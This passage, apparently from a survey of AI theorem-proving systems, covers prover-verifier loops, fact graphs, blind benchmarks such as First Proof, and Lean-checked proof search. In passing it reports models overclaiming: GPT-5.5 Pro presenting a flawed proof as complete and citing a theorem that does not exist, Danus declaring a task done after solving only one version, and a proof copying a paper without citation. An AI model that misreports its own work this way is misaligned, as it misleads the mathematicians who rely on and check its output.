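That leaves four results that appear to be new, two of which settle only part of a problem. The experts thought none of the four would make a research paper by itself, although mathematicians working with Aletheia and Deep Think extended one into a paper. Feng and colleagues conclude that many of these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them, not because they were hard.

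### First Proof, February 2026

First Proof began in February 2026 with ten lemmas that its eleven organisers had already proved. They withheld their proofs and gave everyone about a week to try the problems.

Aletheia ran twice on ten problems, with a different base model each time. Both runs returned solutions to the same six problems and none for the other four. For each of the six, most of the experts consulted judged at least one solution correct, meaning publishable after minor revisions. On problem 8, only five of the seven experts did.

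The score of six out of ten counts the better of two runs' solutions to each problem, chosen after experts had read both. One run misread problem 5, and the other had a critical flaw in problem 7 and an inadequate proof of problem 8. Experts therefore accepted 9 of the 12 solutions, and a mathematician with only one of the runs would have had one or two wrong proofs among six.

Problem 7 was the most substantial of the six. A book had listed it as an open problem before mathematicians solved it, and Aletheia's proof differed enough from theirs that DeepMind's mathematicians wrote it up separately. Solving Problem 7 took Aletheia about ten times as much computation as any problem it had solved before.

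In the organisers' tests, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved two of the ten problems without a loop. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at all ten by an unreleased model. According to Feng and colleagues, experts regard five of those solutions as correct, but people had given the model some guidance that OpenAI did not disclose.

### Rethlas's theorems

*On Some Open Problems in Commutative Algebra Resolved by Rethlas* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents solutions to eight published problems. Rethlas wrote the proofs without human intervention, and experts then verified them. Six problems come from a collection on commutative rings and two from a survey of Boij–Söderberg theory, which studies the tables of numbers that describe certain algebraic objects.

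Six of the eight solutions are counterexamples. Two of these amount to one result, because they use the same ring and the second answer follows from the first by definition. The paper reports only solved problems, so it gives no success rate.

Liu describes three further results:

- **Cocharacters.** Two matrices with rational entries that are similar over the complex numbers are already similar over the rationals. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, suggested a comparable question about cocharacters, which are copies of the multiplicative group mapped into a larger algebraic group. If two of them become conjugate over a larger field, are they already conjugate over the original one? Mathematicians knew the answer in special cases. Rethlas proved that it is always yes for connected smooth affine groups, apart from the faulty citation described earlier.
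- **Matroids.** A matroid is an abstract version of linear independence, and each one has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial. A 2017 conjecture said that all the roots of these polynomials are real numbers. Rethlas found a counterexample.
- **The Manin constant.** Rethlas, with OSVerify as its verifier, proved the Manin constant conjecture with no human guidance. The conjecture had been open for more than 55 years. Liu, who helped write the paper on it, calls the automated proof correct but does not name an outside expert who checked it.

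People did important work on the matroid result after the loop had finished. If a polynomial has positive coefficients and only real roots, its coefficients are log-concave, which means that the square of each is at least the product of its two neighbours. Log-concave coefficients are also unimodal, so they never rise again after falling. But a polynomial with log-concave coefficients may have no real roots, as with 1 + *x* + *x*².

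Rethlas's counterexample therefore left open an older conjecture from 2016 that the coefficients are always log-concave. Its human users turned the construction into a general method and found polynomials that are not even unimodal, which disproves both conjectures. Liu points out that the agent had not generalized its construction or connected it to the older conjecture.

Mathematicians can also take turns with the loop. In a project on *p*-adic Hodge theory, a branch of number theory, they proposed the conjectures and Rethlas proved them. Rethlas also showed that one assumption was unnecessary and constructed a counterexample for when another is dropped. Ju and colleagues see this exchange as closer to real research than proving a finished statement.

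### The idea behind one of the proofs

Rethlas's best-documented result concerns a question D. D. Anderson asked in 2014, whether two properties of certain rings always occur together. A ring is a system in which one can add, subtract and multiply, and these rings also have a notion of small elements. Among power series in *x*, for instance, a series with no constant term is small, and *x*¹⁰⁰ is much smaller than *x*². An ideal, such as the set of all multiples of *x*, is a set of elements closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the ring.

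In a decreasing sequence of ideals, each ideal is contained in the one before. The ring is weakly quasi-complete if every decreasing sequence whose ideals share only 0 contains, for any degree of smallness, an ideal whose elements are all that small. It is quasi-complete if the ideals also get arbitrarily close to their common elements when they share more than 0.

Anderson had shown that a ring is quasi-complete exactly when all its quotients are weakly quasi-complete. (A quotient is what remains after setting some elements equal to zero.) Separating the two properties therefore requires a weakly quasi-complete ring with a quotient that is not weakly quasi-complete.

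The proof looks for one through its completion, the larger ring that includes all missing limits, much as the real numbers fill the gaps between the rationals. It makes use of the fact that an element can be prime in a ring and stop being prime in a larger one. The number 5 is prime among the whole numbers, for example, but with complex numbers it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). The argument in Jiang and colleagues goes roughly as follows:

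1. Let *T* be the ring of power series in *u* and *v* in which every term has even degree, such as *u*², *uv* and *v*². The elements of *T* that are divisible by *u* form an ideal *Q*. No single element of *T* generates *Q*. The obvious candidate is *u*, but it has odd degree and so is not in *T*.
2. A theorem by Jensen supplies a smaller ring *A* whose completion is *T*. Elements of *A* factor into primes in only one way, and every nonzero prime ideal of *T* contains a nonzero element of *A*. By a known criterion, this second property makes *A* weakly quasi-complete.
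3. The elements that *A* shares with *Q* form a prime ideal of *A*. Because factorization in *A* is unique, this ideal consists of the multiples of one prime element *a*.
4. In *T*, the multiples of *a* lie inside *Q* but cannot fill it, since no single element generates *Q*. It follows that *a* is not prime in *T*.
5. Now set *a* equal to zero. In the resulting quotient of *A*, a product of nonzero elements is never zero, but in its completion such a product can be zero. Another known criterion says that this quotient is not weakly quasi-complete, so *A* is not quasi-complete.

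Most of the steps use published results, but the choice of *T* and the way the results are combined are new. Finding the proof depended on knowing Jensen's theorem, which has a list of conditions that have to be verified for *T*. Ju and colleagues report that the theorem search engine Matlas was crucial to finding the theorem. The base model, GPT-5.4, might have found the same proof without a verifier if it had had the same search engine.

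The problem's wording may also have helped. Jiang and colleagues phrase it as a request to prove that some ring has one property but not the other. If the prompt used the same wording, the prover did not have to work out whether such a ring exists.

An expert, Shiji Lyu, verified the proof, and a second agent later translated it into Lean. That agent had to fill nontrivial gaps in the prose proof and its references, even though Rethlas's verifier had reported none.

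### Comparisons by the systems' designers

Liu compares the same family of models with and without Rethlas on the three problems listed above.

| Problem | Model in its web interface | With Rethlas |
|---|---|---|
| Cocharacters | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | GPT-5.5: proof in 44 minutes |
| Matroid polynomials | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: unfinished after two prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in 4 h 59 min |
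| Manin constant | GPT-6 Astra: needed many rounds of human guidance | GPT-6 Astra: proof without guidance |

All three results favour the loop, but Rethlas's designers chose the problems and did not give the loop and the web interface equal time. The web interface also has its own tools and agent, so the comparison is not with a bare model.

Choosing the problems after seeing the results can produce, by chance, a table of problems that the loop solves and the model alone does not. Suppose the loop and the model alone each solve half of all problems, independently. For a quarter of the problems, the loop then succeeds and the model alone fails, so a designer who tries twelve problems will find three such cases on average.

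Feng and colleagues compared Aletheia with Deep Think, running on the same base model, and controlled for computation. Deep Think solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved, using about twice as much computation per problem. They also gave Deep Think the prompts behind five research papers, with about as much computation as Aletheia had used. Deep Think essentially matched Aletheia's contribution to three of the papers, although one of its bounds was weaker. It failed on all three prompts for the eigenweights paper and on the more important of two prompts for the paper on independent sets.

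Here too, the selection of problems favours the loop, because Aletheia had already solved all 13. If Aletheia had a 62% chance of solving each one, a second run would also solve only about 8 on average. A fair test would have given Deep Think all 700 problems, including those Aletheia failed to solve. The eigenweights result is harder to explain by selection, because Deep Think failed on three separate prompts.

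### Blind tests by outside referees

The later rounds of First Proof avoid most of these problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten new unpublished problems, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. About 30 experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

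Three of the systems were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times, breaks a problem into steps and checks the work. The fourth was GPT-5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem. According to the Chinese news report *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), the organisers admitted only publicly available models, which excluded Aletheia. The report also describes ProofCouncil, the best-performing harness, as a panel of three chatbots that review and improve ChatGPT's answers.

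| System | Main base model | Problems passed, of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as the model alone, at about 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed two problems that the model alone did not, but it returned nothing for problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's servers. The organisers think it would probably have solved that one too, which may be why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best score as "six or seven". Technical faults also disrupted Momus, so its score is weak evidence of how well its design works.

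The choice of problems in this batch may have put the model alone at a disadvantage. The organisers had tried the problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with a 30-minute limit, and kept ten that none of these models had solved. GPT-5.5 Pro, which they had not used in that trial, then solved five of the ten without a harness. One was problem 6, about lattices built from trees, which two mathematicians had worked on seriously over four to five months. The model's proof cost $11, and all three referees found it correct.

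Problem 5 is the clearest case in which a harness did better. It asks whether heat flowing along a rod, with random noise and an extra push wherever the temperature is exactly zero, can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Without a harness, GPT-5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof that it cannot. But at the key step it cited a theorem that holds for almost every starting state as though it held for every one. The UCLA harness did not produce a complete proof either, but it acknowledged the gap.

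ProofCouncil gave a correct proof that took a different route from the human proof and reached a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. It cost $313 to produce, compared with $11 for the failed attempt by the model alone.

The systems also failed in different ways on problem 4, which none of them solved. GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem. ProofCouncil made some progress and clearly marked the result as unproved. The second kind of failure wastes much less time for a mathematician reading the output.

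Checking did not remove the usual faults, though. Referees of all four systems complained that the proofs explained routine steps in great detail but skipped over hard ones, as An and colleagues had also found in their own experiments. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 2 followed a published paper line by line in places, including its labels, without citing it.

The third batch, in October 2026, used newer models and ten new problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that a wrong solution could now receive a negative score, while a blank solution or one openly presented as partial received zero for correctness. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved 9 of the 10 problems for $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra alone solved 7 for $36. Referees found the citations adequate in 7 of ProofCouncil's solutions and in 4 of Astra's.

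According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), ProofCouncil also used GPT-6 Astra Pro, two Claude models and a Gemini model, so some of its lead may come from better or more varied models rather than from the checking.

A lead of two problems out of ten could also be luck. In the second batch, leaving aside problem 6, ProofCouncil and the model alone had different results on two problems, and ProofCouncil did better on both. If the third batch followed the same pattern, ProofCouncil did better on all four such problems, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen. That is moderate evidence that the harness helps. But for the price of ProofCouncil's run in the third batch, you could ask GPT-6 Astra each question about 50 times. No referees have graded such a comparison, and someone or something would still have to pick the best of the 50 answers.

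A harness did not make up for a weak model. The third batch included Humanize, running on the open model Kimi K3. Its team overlaps with the one behind *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, in which Kimi K3 with a loop solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO. In the third batch, every solution Humanize submitted contained major errors, at a total cost of about $2,000.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026) also found large differences between models in the same loop. Its test uses proofs from theoretical computer science research and allows ten rounds between prover and verifier. Over five runs, the loop covered 18.1% of the proofs with GPT-5.5 and 4.5% with Claude Opus 4.8. Both models score above 95% on recent high-school competitions that require only final answers.

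Harnesses have shown larger gains in tests without referees. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that its system, Ansatz, passed all ten problems of the second batch, compared with four for a plain model, six for Codex and seven for Danus. One of Ansatz's passes was for a partial result. A model verifier did the grading, and the official solutions had already been public for months.

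### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release solves 63% of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27%, and that 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and repaired fourteen within days. The errors that OSVerify found in eleven OpenAI preprints, described earlier, were also repairable.

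Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model received most of the problems in a single prompt. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000. They think this rules out the swarms of thousands of agents that OpenAI had used for an earlier result.

The strongest models may no longer need an external loop. A model that reasons for hours can draft a proof, find a mistake and start again before it answers, which leaves fewer mistakes for a separate verifier to find. First Proof's results are consistent with this. With a single prompt per problem, OpenAI's public models solved two problems in the first batch, five in the second and seven in the third, while the longest permitted proof grew from 5 pages to 12. The batches are not strictly comparable, but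 newer models seem to have raised the number of solved problems more in eight months than ProofCouncil did in either of the last two batches.

The other reading is that the product now runs the loop internally. "A single prompt" describes only what the user typed. Leech and colleagues estimate that a result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. GPT-5's context window held 400,000 tokens, so unless the new model's window is far larger, some software must have divided the work, carried notes from one stage to the next or compared parallel attempts. OpenAI also had to choose which results to release from about 4,000 attempts, which required some form of verification by the model, other software or people.

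If the model checks its own work in one long line of reasoning, an external verifier is mainly useful for catching errors the model keeps missing, such as those OSVerify found. If the product already contains provers and verifiers, the loop still matters, but OpenAI now designs it and outsiders cannot vary its parts.

The published material is not enough to tell which is right. Only ten of the proofs come with their prompts, and for those ten OpenAI released a summary of the model's attempts instead of the full record.

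The release at least states how many problems the model attempted. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's complaint that companies usually announce successes but not failures, and often omit the cost and the amount of human guidance. For their own test, they fixed the conditions in advance, giving five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems, the same published harness and $300 per problem, and requiring proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other systems solved none. Running the same test at the same cost with the verifier switched off would measure what the loop adds on open problems.

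## Why do runs stall, and when is one pair not enough?

Most runs on open problems end without a proof, as both tests on Erdős problems showed. Often the model lacks the idea it needs. But weaknesses in the loop can also make a run stall, and some of them also leave hidden defects in proofs that the verifier accepts.

### Hopeless plans and confused notions

Rethlas has instructions meant to keep its prover from spending the whole run patching a hopeless plan. According to Ju and colleagues, when all of the prover's plans have failed, it starts several subagents, which are further copies of the model with their own contexts. Each subagent works on a different plan and also sees the difficulties that came up in the others. If they all fail too, the prover looks for what the failures have in common before making new plans.

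A prover may also confuse two notions that look alike, as Rethlas did on a problem about matroids, which are an abstract version of linear independence. Some matroids come from an arrangement of complex vectors, from which geometers can build a smooth space. The tangent directions of this space determine the tangent class, an element of an algebraic structure called the K-ring. But the K-ring depends only on the matroid, and it exists even when there are no vectors and no space. The problem was to construct a tangent class for every matroid and prove three properties of it.

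An argument that uses the geometric space covers only the matroids that have one. No arrangement of complex vectors produces the Fano plane, for example, which is a matroid with seven points and seven lines. The K-ring also has two versions, one with whole-number coefficients and one that allows fractions. A class may exist only in the second, just as 2*x* = 3 has a solution only if *x* can be a fraction. *Danus* (2026), the paper on Rethlas's successor, reports that three runs of Rethlas confused notions like these and that none of their drafts passed the verifier.

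### Sources that do not contain what the proof needs

Liu traces how Rethlas came to cite a survey instead of a copyrighted book in its proof about cocharacters. The proof needed Theorem C.2.15 of *Pseudo-reductive Groups*, by Conrad, Gabber and Prasad. The prover searched the web for the theorem by number, found a survey by Conrad and Prasad, and cited Theorem 5.3.2(iv) from it. The survey's proof of that theorem refers back to the book, but the theorem states only part of the book's result.

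Such a citation passes most of a reader's checks because the survey exists, the theorem is on the right subject, and the missing assertion is true. To catch the mistake, the verifier has to compare the theorem's exact wording with exactly how the proof uses it. Rethlas's verifier looks up citations, but it accepted this one.

Misreading a source can also stall a run, even when every step of the proof is valid. In a project on how singularities vary in families, Danus worked from a PDF and read "dimension ≥ 3" in a theorem as "dimension > 3". It then proved every case except dimension three. There was no error for the verifier to find, because the stricter condition only made the theorem weaker, and arguments that use the weaker version are still valid. A mathematician found the misreading, and Danus completed the proof. The opposite mistake, reading a theorem as stronger than it is, is more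 dangerous, as Le Duc's proof about primes between squares showed.

Sometimes the source itself is wrong. In a project on the symmetry of singularities, Danus relied on a paper that defined "nilpotent" incorrectly, and the error spread to a step of the proof. Comparing the proof's definitions with the source's cannot reveal such an error. Human experts found this one when they read the manuscript.

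### Drafts that outgrow the loop

The Rethlas prover rereads its whole draft every round, so its total reading grows with the square of the proof's length. Suppose a proof has 100 lemmas, each with a 100-word statement and a 500-word proof, and the prover adds one lemma per round. Over 100 rounds it reads about 3 million words. If it read only the statements, it would read about 500,000.

Long drafts are also harder to get accepted, even when correct, because Rethlas allows no gaps, however small. Suppose the verifier raises a needless objection to 2% of correct lemmas, independently of one another. A correct draft with 10 lemmas then passes 82% of the time, one with 50 lemmas 36% of the time, and one with 200 lemmas less than 2% of the time. The prover can answer each objection, but the next verifier has a fresh context and may find a different trivial gap. A run can therefore reach its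 iteration limit even though its proof was correct from the start.

Rethlas gives one verdict on the whole document and keeps no store of approved lemmas, so a lemma that was fine in one round is checked again in the next. If the verifier could approve each lemma separately, and the approval lasted, the prover would have to resubmit only about four of the 200 lemmas.

A single document also makes it hard to add more provers. While one prover changes the conditions of Lemma 4, another may be writing Lemma 9 using the old conditions. Liu describes Rethlas as a depth-first search, which follows one hypothesis as far as it goes before trying another. Its subagents can explore several plans in parallel, but their results must go into the same draft.

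In *STAR-PólyaMath*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues similarly list accumulating hallucinations and fragmented memory among the failures of existing systems on problems that need long reasoning.

### A graph of accepted facts

Danus replaces the single draft with a collection of separately verified statements. A main agent plans the work and gives each prover, usually three to nine of them, one small claim to prove. A prover submits its claim and proof to a new verifier instance, which sees only the submission and the earlier results it cites. If the verifier accepts the claim, Danus stores it as a "fact", together with its proof and a list of the facts it relies on. The facts and their dependencies form a graph.

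Danus enforces this division of labour by limiting which tools each agent can use. The main agent cannot submit facts, and a prover cannot accept the facts it submits. A run has no fixed number of rounds and ends when the original problem statement becomes a fact.

Several provers can now work on different approaches without editing the same text, and each can use what the others have established. Mistakes are also easier to contain. If someone finds an error in a fact, Danus revokes that fact and every fact that depends on it, directly or indirectly. After the experts pointed out the wrong definition of "nilpotent", Danus revoked 23 facts, found a correct reference and rebuilt the proof from what was left.

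Four of the six case studies in *Danus* give both the number of accepted facts and the number that the final proof uses. The figure for tangent classes in the last column comes from Liu.

| Problem | Mathematical help from people | Facts accepted | Facts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the Matryoshka numbers | None | 100 | 37 |
| An index conjecture for foliations | A method for two of five cases, and hints towards a stronger result | 784 | 77 |
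| Symmetry of singularities | Pointing out the wrong definition | 687 | About 10 |
| Tangent classes of matroids | Pointing out that the solution covered only the version with fractions | 3,157 | 499 |

The Matryoshka problem was the easiest of these. The numbers begin 1, 2, 10, 72, and the conjecture gives their rate of growth, including a constant of about 0.00543. Danus proved it in about 90 minutes, and its log contains one proof attempt and no dead ends. A single prover-verifier pair might also have proved it, though GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its web interface, made no useful progress.

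The final paper can be wrong even when the facts it draws on are right. A list of hundreds of facts is unreadable, so the main agent has to condense it, and errors tend to appear where the agent compresses several facts into one step. In the project on families of singularities, the first manuscript misstated a key lemma, although the fact behind it was correct. Danus sends each manuscript back to the verifier. The verifier rejected this one, and the main agent corrected it.

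### The tangent-class run

After the three failed Rethlas runs, the same group gave Danus the same prompt. *Tangent classes of matroids and wonderful compactifications* (Cheng and Liu, 2026) reports that the run took about five days, with about 50 hours of active work by seven provers. The log contains 636 proof attempts, 496 obstacles, 151 counterexamples and 25 dead ends. These categories don't separate hopeless plans from confused notions or faulty citations, so we can't tell from the log why the provers got stuck.

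Danus accepted 3,157 facts. Liu says the theorem needs 499 of them, while the *Danus* paper and Cheng and Liu both say 664. The larger count may include more of the separate proof of the version with fractions, which the *Danus* paper gives in full. None of the three sources explains the difference.

By the larger count, 2,493 facts went unused:

- 849 were background calculations, such as checks of small cases.
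- 587 came from other attempts at the whole-number version.
- 562 were conditional results of the form "if this holds, then so does that".
- 229 were alternative proofs.
- 178 restated published results in the project's notation.
- 88 were miscellaneous.

Many of these would have been useful even though no proof cites them. For example, checking a small case can show that a conjectured formula is wrong before a prover spends hours on it.

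The *Danus* paper attributes Danus's success and Rethlas's failure to how the models were organised, since both systems used the same model for proving and checking. But Danus also had a main agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, which consulted GPT-5.5 Pro 13 times. Danus also ran for much longer, with seven provers working for 50 hours, or up to 350 prover-hours, whereas a Rethlas run typically takes one to five. Giving Rethlas a similar total would mean dozens of runs instead of three. The experiment shows that Danus could solve a problem that Rethlas could not solve in three attempts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the fact graph.

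Danus also partly fell into the confusion that had stopped Rethlas. It declared the task finished after solving only the version with fractions, and extended the result to whole numbers after people pointed this out. The confusion was partly due to the prompt, which used one symbol for both classes. But checking every step separately doesn't help if the system has misunderstood the question, as happened in many of Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems.

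### Why a false acceptance costs more

In a single-pair loop, a false lemma that passes one check may still fail the next, because each new verifier reads the whole draft. In a fact graph, provers use accepted facts without deriving them again, so an error can go unnoticed for the rest of the run. The provers may then build more facts on it, and the verifier can find nothing wrong with those proofs because each follows correctly from the facts it cites.

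Suppose a share *ε* of accepted facts are wrong, and errors occur independently. If a theorem rests on *n* facts, the chance that all are right is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* = 1%, this chance is 96% for 4 facts, 69% for 37, 46% for 77 and less than 1% for 499. For a 90% chance that all 499 are right, *ε* would have to be about 0.02%, or one wrong fact in 4,700.

This calculation is somewhat pessimistic because a fact can be true even if its proof is faulty. In the tangent-class paper, for example, Danus treated one lemma in the proof of the third property as proved without a valid argument. The lemma is true and has a short proof, so the theorem still holds.

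The *Danus* paper reports only a handful of verifier errors across six projects, most of them caused by faulty references. However, the experts checked the finished manuscripts, which leave out most facts, so errors among the thousands of unused facts could easily have gone unnoticed, though they may have sent the search in the wrong direction. Liu, who helped build Danus, lists occasional false acceptances among its limitations and compares false lemmas piling up in the graph to a denial-of-service attack. Adding provers makes this worse unless the verifier also becomes stricter. OSVerify can take over the checking, but Liu warns that combining it with a system of this size may be very expensive.

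### When more provers do not help

Adding provers helps when the model can already produce the necessary ideas and the hard part is finding and combining them. If no single call to the model would produce the right idea, extra provers mostly collect shallow results around the problem, according to the *Danus* paper.

This happened in the project on foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into curves or surfaces. Danus divided the problem into five cases and solved three with a method the experts hadn't expected. It searched for hours without solving the other two, which the experts considered easier because a clear approach already existed. The provers had stalled because they did not try a simplification procedure that a mathematician and others had recently developed. After he suggested it in a one-line hint, Danus solved both cases.

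### Pharos and the Miyaoka–Mori criterion

Pharos, the successor to Danus, found a new idea without such a hint. The problem came from Guo and Xie's *Constructing Rational Curves via Jets on Projective Varieties with Non-Nef Canonical Bundle* (2026). A rational curve is one whose coordinates can be written as ratios of polynomials in a single parameter *t*. For example, ((1 − *t*²)/(1 + *t*²), 2*t*/(1 + *t*²)) traces a circle. The Miyaoka–Mori criterion (1986) applies to a curve *C* in a smooth space defined by polynomial equations. If the space is positively curved on average along *C*, in a certain algebraic sense, then a rational curve passes through every point of *C*.

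The classical proof goes through number systems in which some prime number equals zero, and Guo and Xie wanted a proof that avoids them. Their conversations with AI systems had led only to dead ends. According to Liu, GPT-6 Astra Pro failed in its web interface even after many rounds of guidance. Pharos, with GPT-6 Astra in every role, found a proof in 19 hours and 57 minutes. The proof uses four of the 273 facts Pharos accepted.

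| Fact | Accepted after | Relies on | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 h 27 min | – | Turns a suitable family of polynomial paths into a surface that contains a copy of *C* |
| B | 5 h 42 min | A | Finds a rational curve through each point of *C*, given such a family |
| C | 19 h 46 min | – | Constructs the family from the curvature condition |
| D | 19 h 57 min | B, C | The theorem |

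If fact A had turned out wrong, the system would have had to remove B and D as well, but it could have kept C.

Fact C contains the new idea. It starts with paths that satisfy the space's equations only approximately, up to the power *t*ᵏ. The curvature condition forces the higher coefficients of these paths to be zero. If *k* is large enough, each remaining path is a polynomial in *t* of degree less than *k*/δ, where δ is the highest degree of any equation. Substituting the path into an equation therefore gives a polynomial of degree less than *k*. Since its coefficients up to *t*ᵏ are zero, the polynomial is zero, and the path satisfies the equation exactly.

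Pharos began with seven approaches, largely taken from the literature, and refined them into 30 narrower ones. The main agent tracked the state of each approach on a "route board" and moved provers between them. One prover spent about 16 hours on an approach that yielded 26 facts, none of which appear in the final proof. A single prover-verifier pair that started with that approach could have spent its entire run on it. Because Pharos had seven provers, the other six kept working, and combining facts from two approaches gave the theorem.

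About 19 hours into the run, Guo and Xie saw a progress report that proposed approaches they had already found hopeless, and they suggested stopping. The Pharos team kept going because the system still listed a promising direction, and the system produced the proof an hour later. This suggests that a list of familiar dead ends is weak evidence that a run has stalled for good. But it is only one case, and a run that continues for another ten hours and finds nothing is less likely to appear in a paper.

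Guo and Xie had meant to give Pharos their notes on failed approaches, but the files were accidentally left out. A second run with these notes reached essentially the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes, with 118 facts. Within the first hour, Pharos found counterexamples to the directions suggested in the notes. None of those directions became part of the proof, but the counterexamples showed more precisely what was missing. With only one run with notes and one without, we can't tell how much of the eight-hour difference was luck.

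### Costs, and the parts that became unnecessary

The first Pharos run used slightly less than two weeks' allowance of a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro subscription, or about $92. The models read 2.5 billion tokens and wrote 20 million. About 95% of the tokens read were cached, so the provider could reuse earlier processing. The verifier wrote nearly a third of the output. Cheng and Liu do not give a cost for the tangent-class run.

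Human checking also takes time. The *Danus* paper says that experts often needed a week or two to check what the system had produced in a day or two.

Pharos needed far fewer facts than Danus partly because its facts are much larger. Half of them have proofs of more than about 2,200 words, so four facts can fill a paper. In the tangent-class run, each prover produced an accepted fact about every seven minutes, compared with every half hour in the Pharos run. Larger facts also fail more often. The verifier rejected 97 of 382 submissions to Pharos, or 25%. Danus logged 3,422 checks for 3,157 facts, so if each fact has its own entry, at most 8% were rejections. Having fewer facts doesn't necessarily lower the risk of error, because a long proof has more places for a mistake. Pharos revoked one accepted fact because of a quantifier error and then proved it again.

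The larger tasks became possible because GPT-6 Astra was better at mathematics than the GPT-5.5 provers in Danus. Liu reports that Danus held stronger models back by giving them such small steps. Pharos also dropped the outside consultant, GPT-5.5 Pro, and replaced periodic summaries with the route board. It kept the fact graph, the separate verifier and the limited context for each agent. Liu argues that parts of a system that make up for a model's weaknesses become unnecessary as models improve, while parts that organise a long task do not obviously depend on how strong the model is. The two systems worked on different problems with different models, so we can't tell from their results how much the redesign contributed.

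Liu recommends Rethlas for problems whose solution may have a simple logical structure, and Danus or Pharos for those that need many lemmas. A one-branch run of Rethlas with OSVerify uses less than 20% of a weekly Pro allowance, while Danus or Pharos uses about a full week's allowance every 12 hours. Nobody can be sure in advance how many lemmas an open problem needs, so it makes sense to start with one pair and read the rejected drafts. A larger system has a good chance of helping if a promising plan keeps failing at different lemmas. If every plan fails at the same step, a hint from an expert may help more than another six provers.

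## What changes when a proof assistant does the checking?

In Danus's fact graph, one false lemma that gets past the model verifier can invalidate every result built on it. A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of that risk, because its kernel checks every step of a formal proof. The loop's structure stays the same, but the prover writes Lean code and the compiler replaces the model verifier, with its error messages serving as the error report.

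### The compiler's error report

A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics. After each one, Lean can display the goal, which is what remains to be proved, and the facts available for proving it.

The exchange below is constructed. It comes from a Lean proof of the earlier example, that every cyclic number above 2 is odd. The prover has assumed that *n* is even and is looking for a contradiction. Lean displays:

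```
n : ℕ
h : 2 < n
hc : n.Coprime n.totient
heven : Even n
⊢ Even n.totient
```

The last line is the goal, that φ(*n*) is even. Lean's library has a lemma for this, and the prover applies it to the fact that *n* is even:

```
exact Nat.totient_even heven
```

The compiler rejects the step with this message:

```
Application type mismatch: The argument
  heven
has type
  Even n
but is expected to have type
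  2 < n
```

The lemma requires *n* to be above 2, and the prover has supplied the wrong fact. The right one is in the list under the name `h`, so the repair changes one word:

```
exact Nat.totient_even h
```

The failed step resembles the mistake in the example's first draft, which claimed that φ(*n*) is even for every even *n*. A model verifier could have pointed out that φ(2) = 1. The compiler's message shows only that this lemma needs a different condition. If the theorem had lacked "above 2", the prover would have received the same message but had no `h` to repair the step. It would then have had to discover that the claim was false.

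Lean's error messages also need some interpretation. The examples in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (2026) may contain several faults, while the compiler reports only the first. The repair prompt in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* tells the model to fix early syntax errors first, because they can cause later ones. On easier problems, using the messages brings a modest gain. In *Gödel's Poetry*, Davis (2025) cites a 32-billion-parameter prover that solved 88.1% of a set of mostly school-level problems within 32 attempts, and 90.4% when it could also correct its proofs using Lean's errors.

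The greater benefit is knowing when to stop. If the checker never accepts a wrong proof, a user can run hundreds of attempts and keep the first that passes. With Huang and Yang's model verifier, the same policy produced mostly wrong or incomplete solutions on hard problems.

The rate is not quite zero in practice, because Lean can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have patched it. Checking a proof again with an independently written kernel helps if the second kernel doesn't have the same bug.

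### Nine Erdős problems

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested Lean-checked loops on open problems. Their Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a Lean file that contains a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. This placeholder closes any goal, so a file can compile while parts of the proof are missing.

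In the basic agent, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work independently. Each copy edits the file, and Lean compiles it after every edit and returns any errors. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the model writes the lessons from that session into a comment, and the next session starts from there. The run ends when one copy has a complete proof.

The stronger agent has two additions:

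- **AlphaProof** is a separate system, trained by reinforcement learning, that searches for Lean proofs of small goals. It can return a proof, a disproof or a failure. A disproof tells the prover that the goal itself is false, which a compiler error does not.
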